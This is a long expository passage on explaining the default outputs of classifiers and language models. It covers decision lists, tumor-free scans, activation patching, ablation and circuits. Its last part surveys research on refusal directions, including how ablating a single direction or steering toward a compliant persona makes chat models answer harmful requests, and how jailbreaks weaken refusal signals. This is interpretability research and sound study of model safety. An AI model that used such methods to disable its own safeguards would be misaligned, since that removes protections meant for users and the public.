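An input gets "yes" exactly when it makes the whole formula true. Finding an input that gets "no" is easy because one false bracket is enough, for example by setting a and b both to false. To find an input that gets "yes", we have to satisfy every bracket at once. That is easy with two brackets, but with thousands it is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

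In this construction only the default rule gives "yes", and finding a "yes" is hard because every earlier rule has to fail, not because the rule is the default. It would be just as hard if we added a new feature d, changed the last line to "else if d, then yes" and put "else no" below it. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also show that, unless every NP-complete problem has a fast solution, no fast method can find a sufficient reason for every prediction of every decision list. Such methods do exist for decision trees, where each output comes with its own path of conditions.

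These are worst cases, and the same paper shows that ordinary ones are manageable. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained decision lists on 360 training sets drawn from 72 datasets, and some lists had more than 2,000 rules. A laptop found every sufficient and contrastive reason for every input within 30 minutes per list. Sufficient reasons averaged between 1 and 15.8 conditions, depending on the dataset, while contrastive reasons averaged at most 2.8. Most inputs had a single sufficient reason and many more contrastive ones, as an allowed message does in the five-trigger filter. But the averages combine default predictions with all the others, so we can't tell from them whether the defaults had longer reasons.

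### Explaining that there is no tumor

Explaining why a medical image classifier reports "no tumor" poses a similar problem, with thousands of pixels in place of five triggers. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) argue that the same definition of an explanation works for both "tumor" and "no tumor". Roughly, an explanation is a set of pixels whose values make the output very likely, and changing some of those pixels, perhaps together with others, would change the output.

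Because tumors are rare, however, some very bad explanations pass the test. Suppose one pixel in a healthy scan is light but would be dark in some scan with a tumor. Nearly every image in which this pixel is light gets "no tumor", because nearly every image does. Changing the pixel along with its neighbors would typically produce "tumor". The pixel therefore passes both parts of the test, although no doctor would accept it as a reason to think the patient is healthy.

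The same thing happens with the five-trigger filter. If each trigger appears in 1% of messages, independently of the others, the filter allows about 95% of messages. If a reason only has to make "allow" 95% likely, the smallest reason is the empty set. If it has to make "allow" 99% likely, it must include four of the five absences. Marques-Silva describes probabilistic explanations as giving up some rigor to be shorter, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines probabilistic versions of both kinds of reason. When a default is also common, its probabilistic explanation can be empty.

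As remedies, Chockler and Halpern propose calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumor, and requiring near certainty. An explanation of "no tumor" would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumor sites. They point out that existing tools could not produce such an explanation, because they rank the pixels by importance and work down the list. A brain tumor can appear anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious ranking to start from.

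Expert radiologists can still explain why a scan shows no tumor, by pointing to the most suspicious regions and saying why none of them is one. Chockler and Halpern show that their definition can reproduce this if we restrict it to the suspicious regions. The explanation then depends on someone's judgment about where tumors are likely, much as an explanation of an allowed message depends on a list of triggers.

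Knowing the size of the smallest possible tumor can shorten the explanation further. Chockler and Halpern note that we can then use a "net" of healthy pixels with gaps too small to contain a tumor. Suppose an image has 100 × 100 pixels, and the classifier reports a tumor whenever it finds a solid dark square of at least 5 × 5. In a completely light image, every fifth pixel in every fifth row is enough to rule out a tumor. That is 400 pixels rather than 10,000, but explaining a reported tumor would take only the 25 pixels of one dark square. If the smallest tumor is 10 × 10, both explanations take 100 pixels.

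*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes sufficient reasons as less insightful for healthy images, because they work by masking parts of an image to locate a tumor. Its method instead constructs an image that is very similar to the healthy one but gets the other classification. This can show a doctor what the model would classify as a tumor in one place. But because the explanation is contrastive, it describes only one change that would reverse the "no tumor" classification, and doesn't show how the model would respond to a dark patch somewhere else.

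Absent features can matter inside a network too. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that become more active when a concept is missing from an image. A neuron can work this way if it has a source of positive input and a negative connection from a neuron that detects the concept. For example, an image classifier may recognize an Irish setter by the absence of other breeds' snouts as well as the presence of a setter's snout. Ordinary attribution on a photo of a setter can't reveal the role of the missing snouts, because it scores only what is in the photo.

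Hesse and colleagues get around the problem by computing the attribution for "Irish setter" on photos of other things. If a spaniel's snout gets a negative score there, its absence probably helps the model recognize setters, though they caution that noise can also produce negative scores. They argue that counterfactual explanations generally can't explain such neurons, because swapping a spaniel's snout into a photo of a setter also removes the setter's own snout, and we can't tell which change mattered. So a comparison can reveal that an absence matters if the researcher tries inputs that contain the missing thing. As with the filter, the result is a list of things whose absence matters, limited to those that appear in the photos.

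### Defaults with short reasons

Some defaults always have short reasons, like the mail program's "no link". A bank vault that opens only if five people turn their keys at the same time is locked by default. When nobody has turned a key, any one of the unturned keys is a sufficient reason for the vault to be locked, but the only contrastive reason contains all five. Unlike the filter, the vault has a short sufficient reason for its default and a long one for its deviation.

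More generally, suppose a system has t possible triggers, each of which needs m conditions, and no two triggers share a condition. The reason for a deviation has m members, because we must fix every condition of one trigger. The reason for the default has t members, because we must fix one failed condition for each trigger. For the filter, t is 5 and m is 1, and for the vault, t is 1 and m is 5. The default has the longer reason only if there are more triggers than conditions per trigger.

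The length of the reason for an output doesn't depend on how often that output occurs. Suppose each of the filter's five triggers is present in half of all messages, independently of the others. The filter then allows only 1 message in 32 and blocks the other 96.9%. Blocking is now the usual output, as refusal was for the chat model that the pranksters found, but one trigger is still enough to explain why a message was blocked, while explaining why one was allowed still requires the absence of all five.

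A text classifier built by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) seems at first to have a default that is easier to explain than the deviation. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, they treat each prediction as a debate. Every known pattern that occurs in the text becomes an argument for one class or the other, and its strength depends on the pattern's weight in the model. Every debate also includes what they call the default argument, which comes from the model's constant term.

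In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's spam detector, the default argument supports "not spam" with a strength of 5.8, far more than any other argument. A message that matches no pattern would have about a 0.3% probability of being spam. They counted how many supporting arguments it took to outweigh the opposing ones. The default argument was generally enough for "not spam", while "spam" needed four to six supporting arguments to cover 80% of cases. In two other classifiers, for clothing reviews and fake hotel reviews, the default argument was much weaker (0.26 and 0.69), and both classes needed about the same number of supporting arguments.

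But this count takes the default argument as given and ignores absent patterns, because only patterns that occur in the text can become arguments. A sufficient reason has to include absent patterns. To simplify, suppose there are 100 patterns that can each occur independently, that each one adds exactly 1 to the score for spam, and that the constant subtracts 5.8. Any six patterns are then enough to guarantee "spam". To guarantee "not spam" for a message with no patterns, we have to hold 95 of them absent, because only then are too few left to reach six. The message also has more than a billion contrastive reasons, since adding any six of the 100 patterns would change the output. The default is therefore easier to explain than "spam" if we accept the constant as given, but much harder if we want features that guarantee it.

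The real patterns are not independent, which shortens the list. One pattern may be a special case of another, so ruling out the general one rules out both. Marques-Silva notes that some combinations of features may be impossible, and that researchers can take such constraints into account. If any message containing a threat also had to contain a slur, the absence of a slur would rule out both, and the five-trigger filter's reason for allowing a message would shrink from five members to four.

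These lengths may also depend on the vocabulary. "Fewer than six patterns are present" and "the message contains none of the five triggers" are both short sentences. For a filter that someone wrote by hand, a short sentence seems to be enough, because anyone who wants the details can read the list. But a trained network comes with no written list, and the short sentence is useful only if we know what counts as a trigger.

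However, a network's internal units may allow a shorter explanation. Suppose the filter has one internal unit that turns on if any of the five triggers is present, and its output depends only on that unit. To explain an allowed message by its words, we still have to list all five absent triggers. But we could instead say that the unit is off, which guarantees that the filter allows the message, just as the unit being on guarantees a block. We would then need the five absences only to explain why the unit is off.

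## What cancels when activations are compared

The company's message filter was easier to explain once we could point to an internal unit that is off whenever the filter allows a message. Researchers can find such units in real networks by comparing activations. If they record every unit in the filter on blocked and allowed messages, this unit will stand out because its value differs. A unit with the same value on both won't, even if the filter can't work without it.

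### Subtracting one average from another

The simplest comparison is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, A and B, records the activation vector h at the same layer each time, and subtracts the averages:

v = (mean of h over A) − (mean of h over B)

Researchers use such vectors to study refusal and personas, among other things. For example, suppose the mean activation is (10, 4) on set A and (10, 0) on set B. Then v is (0, 4), because the 10 that both means share cancels.

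Whether this matters depends on how the rest of the network uses the first number. Suppose the prompts in A ask for poems, those in B ask for prose, and the model writes in English whenever the two numbers add up to more than 8. The totals are 14 and 10, so it writes in English for both sets. Without the shared 10, it wouldn't write in English for either set, so the vector v can't explain why it does. But suppose the model also makes its lines rhyme whenever the second number is above 2, whatever the first number is. Then v leaves out nothing we need to explain the rhyming.

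The shared part can also control how much the difference affects the next layer. Many language models rescale each vector to a standard length before the next layer uses it. In (10, 4), the second number is only 37% of the vector's length, but in (0, 4) it would be 100%.

Activations in real models have a lot in common. A blog post on GPT-2 models, *understanding counterbalancing subtractions*, points out that the mean activation at any layer is far from zero. People who steer a model by adding the activations from one prompt often subtract those from another, and the post suggests that this works partly because it removes the shared mean. The post does not test the idea systematically. If it is right, the subtraction helps with steering by removing something needed to explain the model's default behavior.

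The best evidence that a shared constant can matter is in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They found that a handful of activations are thousands of times larger than the rest and barely depend on the input. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged about 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median activation was about 0.2. At most four of these appeared in a text, at its first token and its first period or line break. A difference in means would cancel nearly all of their value.

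Sun and colleagues then changed these activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75% and left it unable to predict ordinary text. Setting them to their average values instead gave an accuracy of 68.94%. So the model depends on these activations, but not on how they vary from one text to another.

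The collapse might only mean that the model can't handle such an unfamiliar vector. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm, but that changed the values by about 0.2 rather than 2,557. A training experiment gives better evidence. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit constants built into their attention mechanism, the models did not develop massive activations. This suggests that ordinary models use massive activations as a substitute for such constants.

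A constant can also be explained without comparing prompts. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, traced massive activations to a single number in the input to one block of the network. When that number is extreme enough, the block's output is approximately a mixture of a few columns of its weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation. This explains where the constant comes from, but not why a chat model answers as it does.

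### Swapping activations between two runs

A difference in means shows where two sets of prompts diverge, but not whether the divergence affects the output. Activation patching tests this by copying activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it should complete with "Paris". The researcher saves its activations.
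2. In the corrupted run, the model receives "The Colosseum is in", which it should complete with "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the value saved from the clean run.

The component is usually an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP block, which processes each token's vector separately. The researcher then measures how far the output has moved toward "Paris". A common measure is the score the model gives to "Paris" minus the score it gives to "Rome", which we can call D:

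effect = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

If D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. If the component has the same activation in the clean and corrupted runs, the patch replaces a value with itself. The patched run is then identical to the corrupted run, so the effect is exactly zero, however much the model relies on that component.

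In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a positive result means only that the patched activations deal with the difference between the two prompts. One of their examples compares "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching will find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that recognize a political leader or make the answer a country, if those work the same way for both prompts.

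D is the difference between two words' scores, so it also cancels the effect of any component that raises both equally. Measuring the probability of "Paris" alone would detect such a component, but wouldn't show whether it raises the score of "Paris" specifically or of European capitals in general.

Changing the second prompt can bring back what the first comparison canceled. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with its Italian translation to find where the model stores the language of the prompt. They also suggest comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" to find what makes the model name a city. As when choosing "bark" as the foil for "barking", the researcher has to think of the shared property before choosing the prompts.

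### Circuits that serve several tasks

Researchers use patching to find circuits, which are small parts of a network that are responsible for a particular behavior. Patching every component separately is slow, so they often estimate the effects with a formula like this one, which Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give as the starting point for their methods:

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the output measure

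A component with the same activation on both inputs again scores zero. Li and Subramani also searched for circuits made of features, which are patterns that a separate tool, a sparse autoencoder, finds in a model's activations. Gemma-2-2B had 425,984 features, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 differed between the clean and corrupted inputs of any one example, and only those received a score. Most of the others were probably inactive on both inputs, since only a few features are active at any token. But a feature that was equally active on both would also have gone unscored.

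Circuits found this way can contain components that aren't specific to a task. Li and Subramani built circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. When the circuits were made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. When the circuits were made of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. A second scoring method gave gaps of 5.4 points for heads and blocks and 26.8 points for neurons.

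The neuron circuits had a different weakness, because they changed from one example to the next. Li and Subramani defined a task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of its examples' circuits. These units made up a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit for heads and blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mainly attended to the marker at the start of the text. So comparing two inputs can reveal general-purpose machinery, which counts against the strong claim that contrastive methods detect only what is special to a deviation. They can detect more because the activations of a whole block are rarely identical on two different inputs. If one block does both arithmetic and the general work of producing text, its score for the arithmetic brings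 the entire block into the circuit, even though the score doesn't measure the block's other work.

### Zero, average and borrowed values

Researchers can also disable a component without choosing a second prompt, which they call ablation. They still have to put some value in place of the component's usual output. Suppose one component outputs 10 on every prompt, and another outputs 8 on half of them and 12 on the other half. The three common kinds of ablation then do the following:

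| Ablation | Replacement | Component that always outputs 10 | Component that outputs 12 on this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Changes to 0 | Changes to 0 |
| Mean | Its average over many prompts | Stays at 10 | Changes to 10 |
| Resample | Its value on another prompt | Stays at 10 | Changes to 8 or stays at 12 |

Only zero ablation exposes the constant 10. Mean ablation could also expose it if the average came from other kinds of text, on which the component outputs something else. But researchers often average over prompts for the same task, which preserves everything those prompts have in common.

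The drawback of zero ablation is that zero may be a very unusual value for the component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, writes that the method is generally not considered principled unless zero is the unit's default value, as it is for the features of a sparse autoencoder. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits need more components to keep working under zero ablation. This could be because the ablated components had been supplying useful constants, or because the zeros disrupt the remaining components.

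In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed how large the disruption can be. They extracted circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models and ablated everything outside those circuits. With resample ablation, circuits in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. With mean ablation, circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68%, and with zero ablation, the larger models fell to near chance.

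Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage. It can delete information about the input, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. They attribute the rest of the damage from those three methods to spoofing.

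Optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the best constant, is a reasonable measure if a component's importance is the information it carries about the particular input. But it is a poor measure for explaining a default, because the best constant can include whatever the component contributes to every input. Massive activations are an extreme case. The model collapses when they are set to zero, but replacing them with their averages did almost no harm, and the best constant by definition does no more harm than the average. They would therefore score as unimportant under optimal ablation. So the extra damage from zero ablation may be partly disruption and partly the loss of constants the model needs, and comparing the two methods can't separate these effects.

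Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and got very similar results. For circuits of heads and blocks, the accuracy drops under the two kinds of ablation correlated at 0.97. This is only weak evidence that constants hardly matter, because they had selected the circuits with a method that gives a constant component a score of zero, so such components had little chance of being tested.

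The gentler methods can also create unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a geometric argument. Suppose a model's activations for some category all lie within 5 units of a central point. One is 5 units to the right of the center and another is 5 units above it. Combining the horizontal position of the first with the vertical position of the second gives a point about 7.1 units from the center, where no natural activation lies. The paper also reports measurements of such shifts in real models, including when patching along a difference in means. The shifts are harmless if later layers ignore them. But in constructed examples, some shifts activated pathways that normal inputs never use and still produced the output the researcher had predicted.

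### When either of two components is enough

Ablation can also miss a cause that has a backup. Suppose component C turns on if A or B is on, and both are on in the clean run but off in the corrupted run. If we replace only A's activation with its value from the corrupted run, B keeps C on, and vice versa. Testing A and B one at a time therefore makes both look irrelevant. The same problem occurs with the five-key vault, since turning any one key leaves the vault locked.

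Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching in the other direction in such cases. Restoring either A or B in the corrupted run turns C on. But this requires a prompt on which both are off. If A and B support a default that persists on every prompt a researcher tries, the researcher has no such prompt to use.

Real backups are usually imperfect. Some attention heads do little until researchers disable another head, and then they partly replace its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of what was lost. If a head adds 10 points to the score of the right answer and its backup restores 7 of them, disabling the head lowers the score by only 3, and the head appears to matter less than it does. A default with several backups could therefore seem to have only weak causes, or none.

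We could disable several components at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Gemma-2-2B has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks, which make 27,261 pairs and more than 2 million groups of three. Deviations can have backups too, since a message with two triggers is still blocked if we delete only one. These studies don't establish that defaults have more backups than deviations do.

A related problem arises when a network actively maintains its usual output. Mueller describes a hiker who sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. If we compared only the outcomes with and without the boulder, we would see no difference and miss the ducking. A model could similarly give its usual answer to two prompts while doing extra work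 on one of them to keep the answer the same.

Measuring something inside the network instead of its final output can help. An earlier study had found a circuit that Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit included a feature for "the next item in a sequence", but not what activates that feature. Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on the feature's activation, and found features earlier in the network that detect individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. The original search had missed these because it kept only components that affected the final output.

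### How the choice of prompts changes the circuit

Patching results depend on the corrupted prompt, partly by design. Suppose the first sentence of a prompt has John and Mary going to a store, and the second breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". A model should complete it with "Mary". If we replace both names throughout, we can find where the model stores them. If we swap the names in the first sentence only, the answer is still "Mary", so we can find what depends on their order. If the second sentence starts with "Alice" instead, neither of the first two names is repeated, so we can find what responds to the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda list several such changes, each used to study something different. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

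Results can also differ even when the question seems to be the same. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the subject of a factual prompt in GPT-2 XL either by swapping it for another subject, as in the Colosseum example, or by adding random noise to its vector. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP blocks peaked clearly around layer 16, at 2 to 5 times the peak with swapped subjects. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, the two methods detected different attention heads in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping, partly because noise seems to produce activations that the model's mechanisms can't process normally.

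The scoring method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. Two scoring methods applied to the same task produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.23, while the better-known of the two methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits with an average overlap of 0.56.

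Different circuits may do the same thing. In the copying task that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, a model receives a series of random words, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. They varied only how common the words were, which gave them 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated searches with equally common words. Depending on the model, the average overlap was 0.39 to 0.80 between repeated searches and 0.37 to 0.76 between frequency groups.

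The researchers then added the connections found in only one frequency group's circuit to the connections shared by all. This improved accuracy on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on the group the added connections came from, so those connections were not really specialized. To check that their tests could detect specialization, the researchers trained small networks to use two separate mechanisms, one for copying from the prompt and one for recalling a memorized answer, and the tests detected the difference. If someone found separate circuits for answered and refused prompts, the same kind of test could show whether they do different things.

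## Refusal directions: what they explain about answering

The direction that controls refusal in chat models is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it stops most refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse ordinary requests. This is one of the clearest explanations of a departure from a language model's default behavior, but it isn't obvious how much it explains about answering.

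### A switch that works both ways

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a vector in each of 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each layer and token position, they calculated a candidate vector as the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful instructions from safety benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behavior as little as possible.

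They then tested the direction on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 new harmless ones. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three benefits of yoga, one model replied that yoga could be dangerous and that people should not attempt it without guidance.

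Removing the direction had little other effect. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 1 to 3.5 points on a test of truthfulness, which includes some questions close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Preliminary experiments suggested that the models' chat personality stayed the same.

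This precision limits how much the refusal direction can explain about answering. A model without the direction still writes fluent English, does arithmetic and replies as an assistant, so those behaviors don't depend on it. Arditi and colleagues selected the vector partly because removing it left other behavior alone, so they were unlikely to find one that answers depend on.

### What the switch leaves open

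When a model gives someone a bread recipe, the refusal direction shows that refusal wasn't triggered, but it doesn't explain the reply's content or tone. It also doesn't explain why the threshold for refusing is where it is. Suppose harmless requests average 2 along the direction, harmful ones average 10, and the model refuses anything above 6. The difference vector has a length of 8. It would have the same length if the model refused only above 9, although the model would then answer many more harmful requests. We could locate the threshold by adding the vector at increasing strengths and recording when each answer becomes a refusal, but that wouldn't explain why the threshold is there.

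*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) lists five hypotheses about this but doesn't establish any of them. One is that refusal depends on surface words such as "bribe". Another is that it depends on how often the training data included that type of harm and refusals of it. A third is that phrasing a request as an engineering problem activates a circuit for following instructions, which competes with refusal and can outweigh it. If the third is right, we can't explain the threshold without explaining part of how the model answers.

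The effect of adding a refusal direction can also depend on context. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that adding one taken from English prompts stopped nearly all harmful answers in Belarusian, but only some in Bashkir and Tajik.

A refusal direction depends on the examples used to calculate it. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) calculated refusal directions from seven safety datasets, using 128 refused and 128 answered examples from each. They counted a direction as successful on a prompt if, at at least one strength, it produced a coherent response of the desired kind, either a refusal or an answer. Depending on the dataset, the success rate ranged from 73% to 99% on Tülu 3 8B, a model with public training data, and from 67% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B.

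Bodin and colleagues argue that a model's own training data gives the best vectors. The dataset that worked best for Tülu was part of its training data, but the second best was not, and it ranked ahead of two others that Tülu had trained on. The dataset that worked best for Tülu also worked best for Llama, which had not trained on any of the seven datasets as far as the researchers know. The choice of examples clearly matters, but some datasets may be better for this purpose whatever the model.

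### Separating harm from refusal

In the usual prompt sets, the model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. The difference vector therefore mixes the model's recognition of harm with its tendency to refuse. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

To separate the two, researchers need the model's mistakes. It may refuse a harmless question about gardening because the question mentions poison, or answer a harmful request that it should have refused. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected such cases for Gemma 2 9B and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones:

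| Prompts compared | What differs | Similarity to the usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful and answered harmless | Harm and refusal | 0.92 |
| Refused harmful and answered harmful | Mainly refusal | 0.47 |
| Refused harmless and answered harmless | Mainly refusal | 0.10 |

The first row shows how similar the usual direction is to the same direction recalculated from new samples. The similarity nearly disappears when all the prompts are harmless, whereas it should have stayed close to the first row's value if the usual direction represented only refusal. Much of the usual direction therefore seems to reflect the difference between harmful and harmless requests. However, the direction for harmless prompts was less stable, with a similarity of 0.77 between versions calculated from separate halves of the data. The harmful requests that the model answered may also have been milder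 than the ones it refused.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sorted prompts into the same four groups and compared activations at two positions in the text. Harmful requests had similar activations at the last token of the user's instruction, whether or not the model went on to answer them. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply, the harmful requests that the model answered had activations similar to those of the harmless requests it answered. This suggests that the model encodes harmfulness first and refusal slightly later.

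Zhao and colleagues point out that the model might instead have misjudged the harm by the time it reached the last token. To test this, they asked the model after each harmless request whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along a direction taken from the instruction's last token changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction usually left the reply at "No", though both directions could make the model refuse harmless requests. The refusal direction can therefore produce a refusal without making the model judge the request harmful.

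*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the position Zhao and colleagues used, in models from 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the measurements mostly reflected which token ended the instruction. A direction that detected only final tokens seems unlikely to make a model call a harmless request harmful, so this result casts more doubt on the grouping of activations than on the question test. *HARC* (2026) also found that harm and refusal were separable, and proposed a training method that ties them together.

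Zhao and colleagues found that in some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the refusal signal was weak but the harm signal stayed strong. If a model can register harm and still answer, the absence of perceived harm can't be the only explanation for answering.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, for example because a request is incomplete or treats the model as a person with a body. Joad and colleagues calculated separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal in three chat models. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and some were nearly perpendicular.

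The middle of that range is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because ten of the eleven directions are computed by subtracting the average of the same pool of harmless prompts. This alone makes them resemble one another. Suppose the averages for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts are all equally far apart. They then form an equilateral triangle, and the directions from the harmless average to the other two meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. Two kinds of refusal could therefore be this similar just because neither resembles a harmless prompt.

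Steering gives better evidence that the directions share something. When Joad and colleagues added any of the eleven directions to Gemma at a strength of 100, the model refused between 88% and 100% of harmless prompts. They conclude that the directions all act on a single control, which raises refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. But when a model refuses nearly everything, the directions have little room to differ. At a strength of 30, refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%. A single control could still explain this range if some directions need a higher strength than others to have the same effect.

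The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. Joad and colleagues asked Gemma how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma replied that it didn't understand. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it explained that it was an AI and could not steal. Across 25 harmful prompts, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal produced by the second direction, and harm, law or ethics in every refusal produced by a general safety direction.

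An on/off switch for refusal doesn't determine a refusal's content or tone, but researchers can study those by comparing one kind of refusal with another. They could study answers the same way, by comparing requests for recipes with requests for poems. Since both kinds of request get answers, the comparison might show what makes a reply a recipe but not what makes it an answer.

### How the switch changes the words

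In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how a refusal vector affects the rest of the network in three chat models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering, and used an approximate form of activation patching to score every connection after the layer where they added the vector. About 10% of these connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

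Three ways of calculating the vector led to nearly the same circuit. The vectors were not very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. The vector mostly changed the information that attention heads passed along, not which tokens they attended to. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the attention patterns at their values from the unsteered run, steering lost only 8.83% of its effect.

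This improves on knowing that a switch exists, because it shows which parts of the network carry the change. But Cheng and colleagues scored only the positions where the steered and unsteered models would choose different next tokens. Suppose a steered model writes "I cannot give you a recipe for bread". The two models probably predict different words at "cannot". At "bread", they may predict the same word, in which case the analysis skips that position. The circuit explains how the model changes from answering to refusing, but it leaves out the computation that both models use to write a sentence about bread.

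Another experiment shows that a model can stop refusing requests without properly answering them. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward a compliant persona, using the difference between prompts that asked for compliance and prompts that asked for the opposite. On 313 forbidden requests, the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the replies were real compliance. Another 56.2% were incoherent or leaked only part of an answer.

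This might just mean that strong steering damages the model. The label for bad replies is also imprecise, because it applied to 25.9% of the replies from a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, before any steering. Still, a procedure that turns off refusal can leave a model that doesn't answer properly, so the absence of refusal is not enough to produce a proper answer.

Zhong and Li were mainly interested in where the persona acts. In Llama, adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer did not bring refusals back, but adding it at a later layer brought back 43%. They conclude that the persona blocks the expression of a refusal the model has already computed. As further evidence, they removed the persona direction, which restored refusals to 96.8%, but they did this at the layer where they had added it, so it mostly undid their own change. Removing it two layers later is a better test. This restored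 refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there had no effect.

### Is answering only the absence of refusal?

A chat model may have no separate mechanism for answering and simply answer whenever nothing makes it refuse. Alternatively, it may have mechanisms for answering that don't show up when researchers compare answering with refusal.

Subtracting the average for answered prompts from the average for refused prompts can give the same vector whether harmful requests add a refusal signal or remove an answering signal. The difference is 8 if harmless requests average 0 along the vector and harmful ones average 8, which means there is a refusal signal. It is also 8 if they average −8 and 0, which means there is an answering signal.

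Removing the direction helps because it sets this value to 0 for every prompt. The model should then answer harmful requests if the vector represents a refusal signal, or refuse harmless ones if it represents an answering signal. With the direction removed, the models that Arditi and colleagues studied answered many more harmful requests and still answered ordinary test questions. This supports the refusal reading, because the models needed no signal along this direction to answer. The evidence would be weaker if the vector mixed both signals, because removing it would then leave part of each in place.

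Base models provide the main evidence for the second reading. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average and the chat models refused 90%, but both refused only 3% of harmless ones. Refusal therefore can't explain why a base model and a chat model reply differently to a request for a bread recipe, since neither is likely to refuse it. When the researchers prompted the base version of Gemma 2 9B in the chat version's usual format, it mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor an answer.

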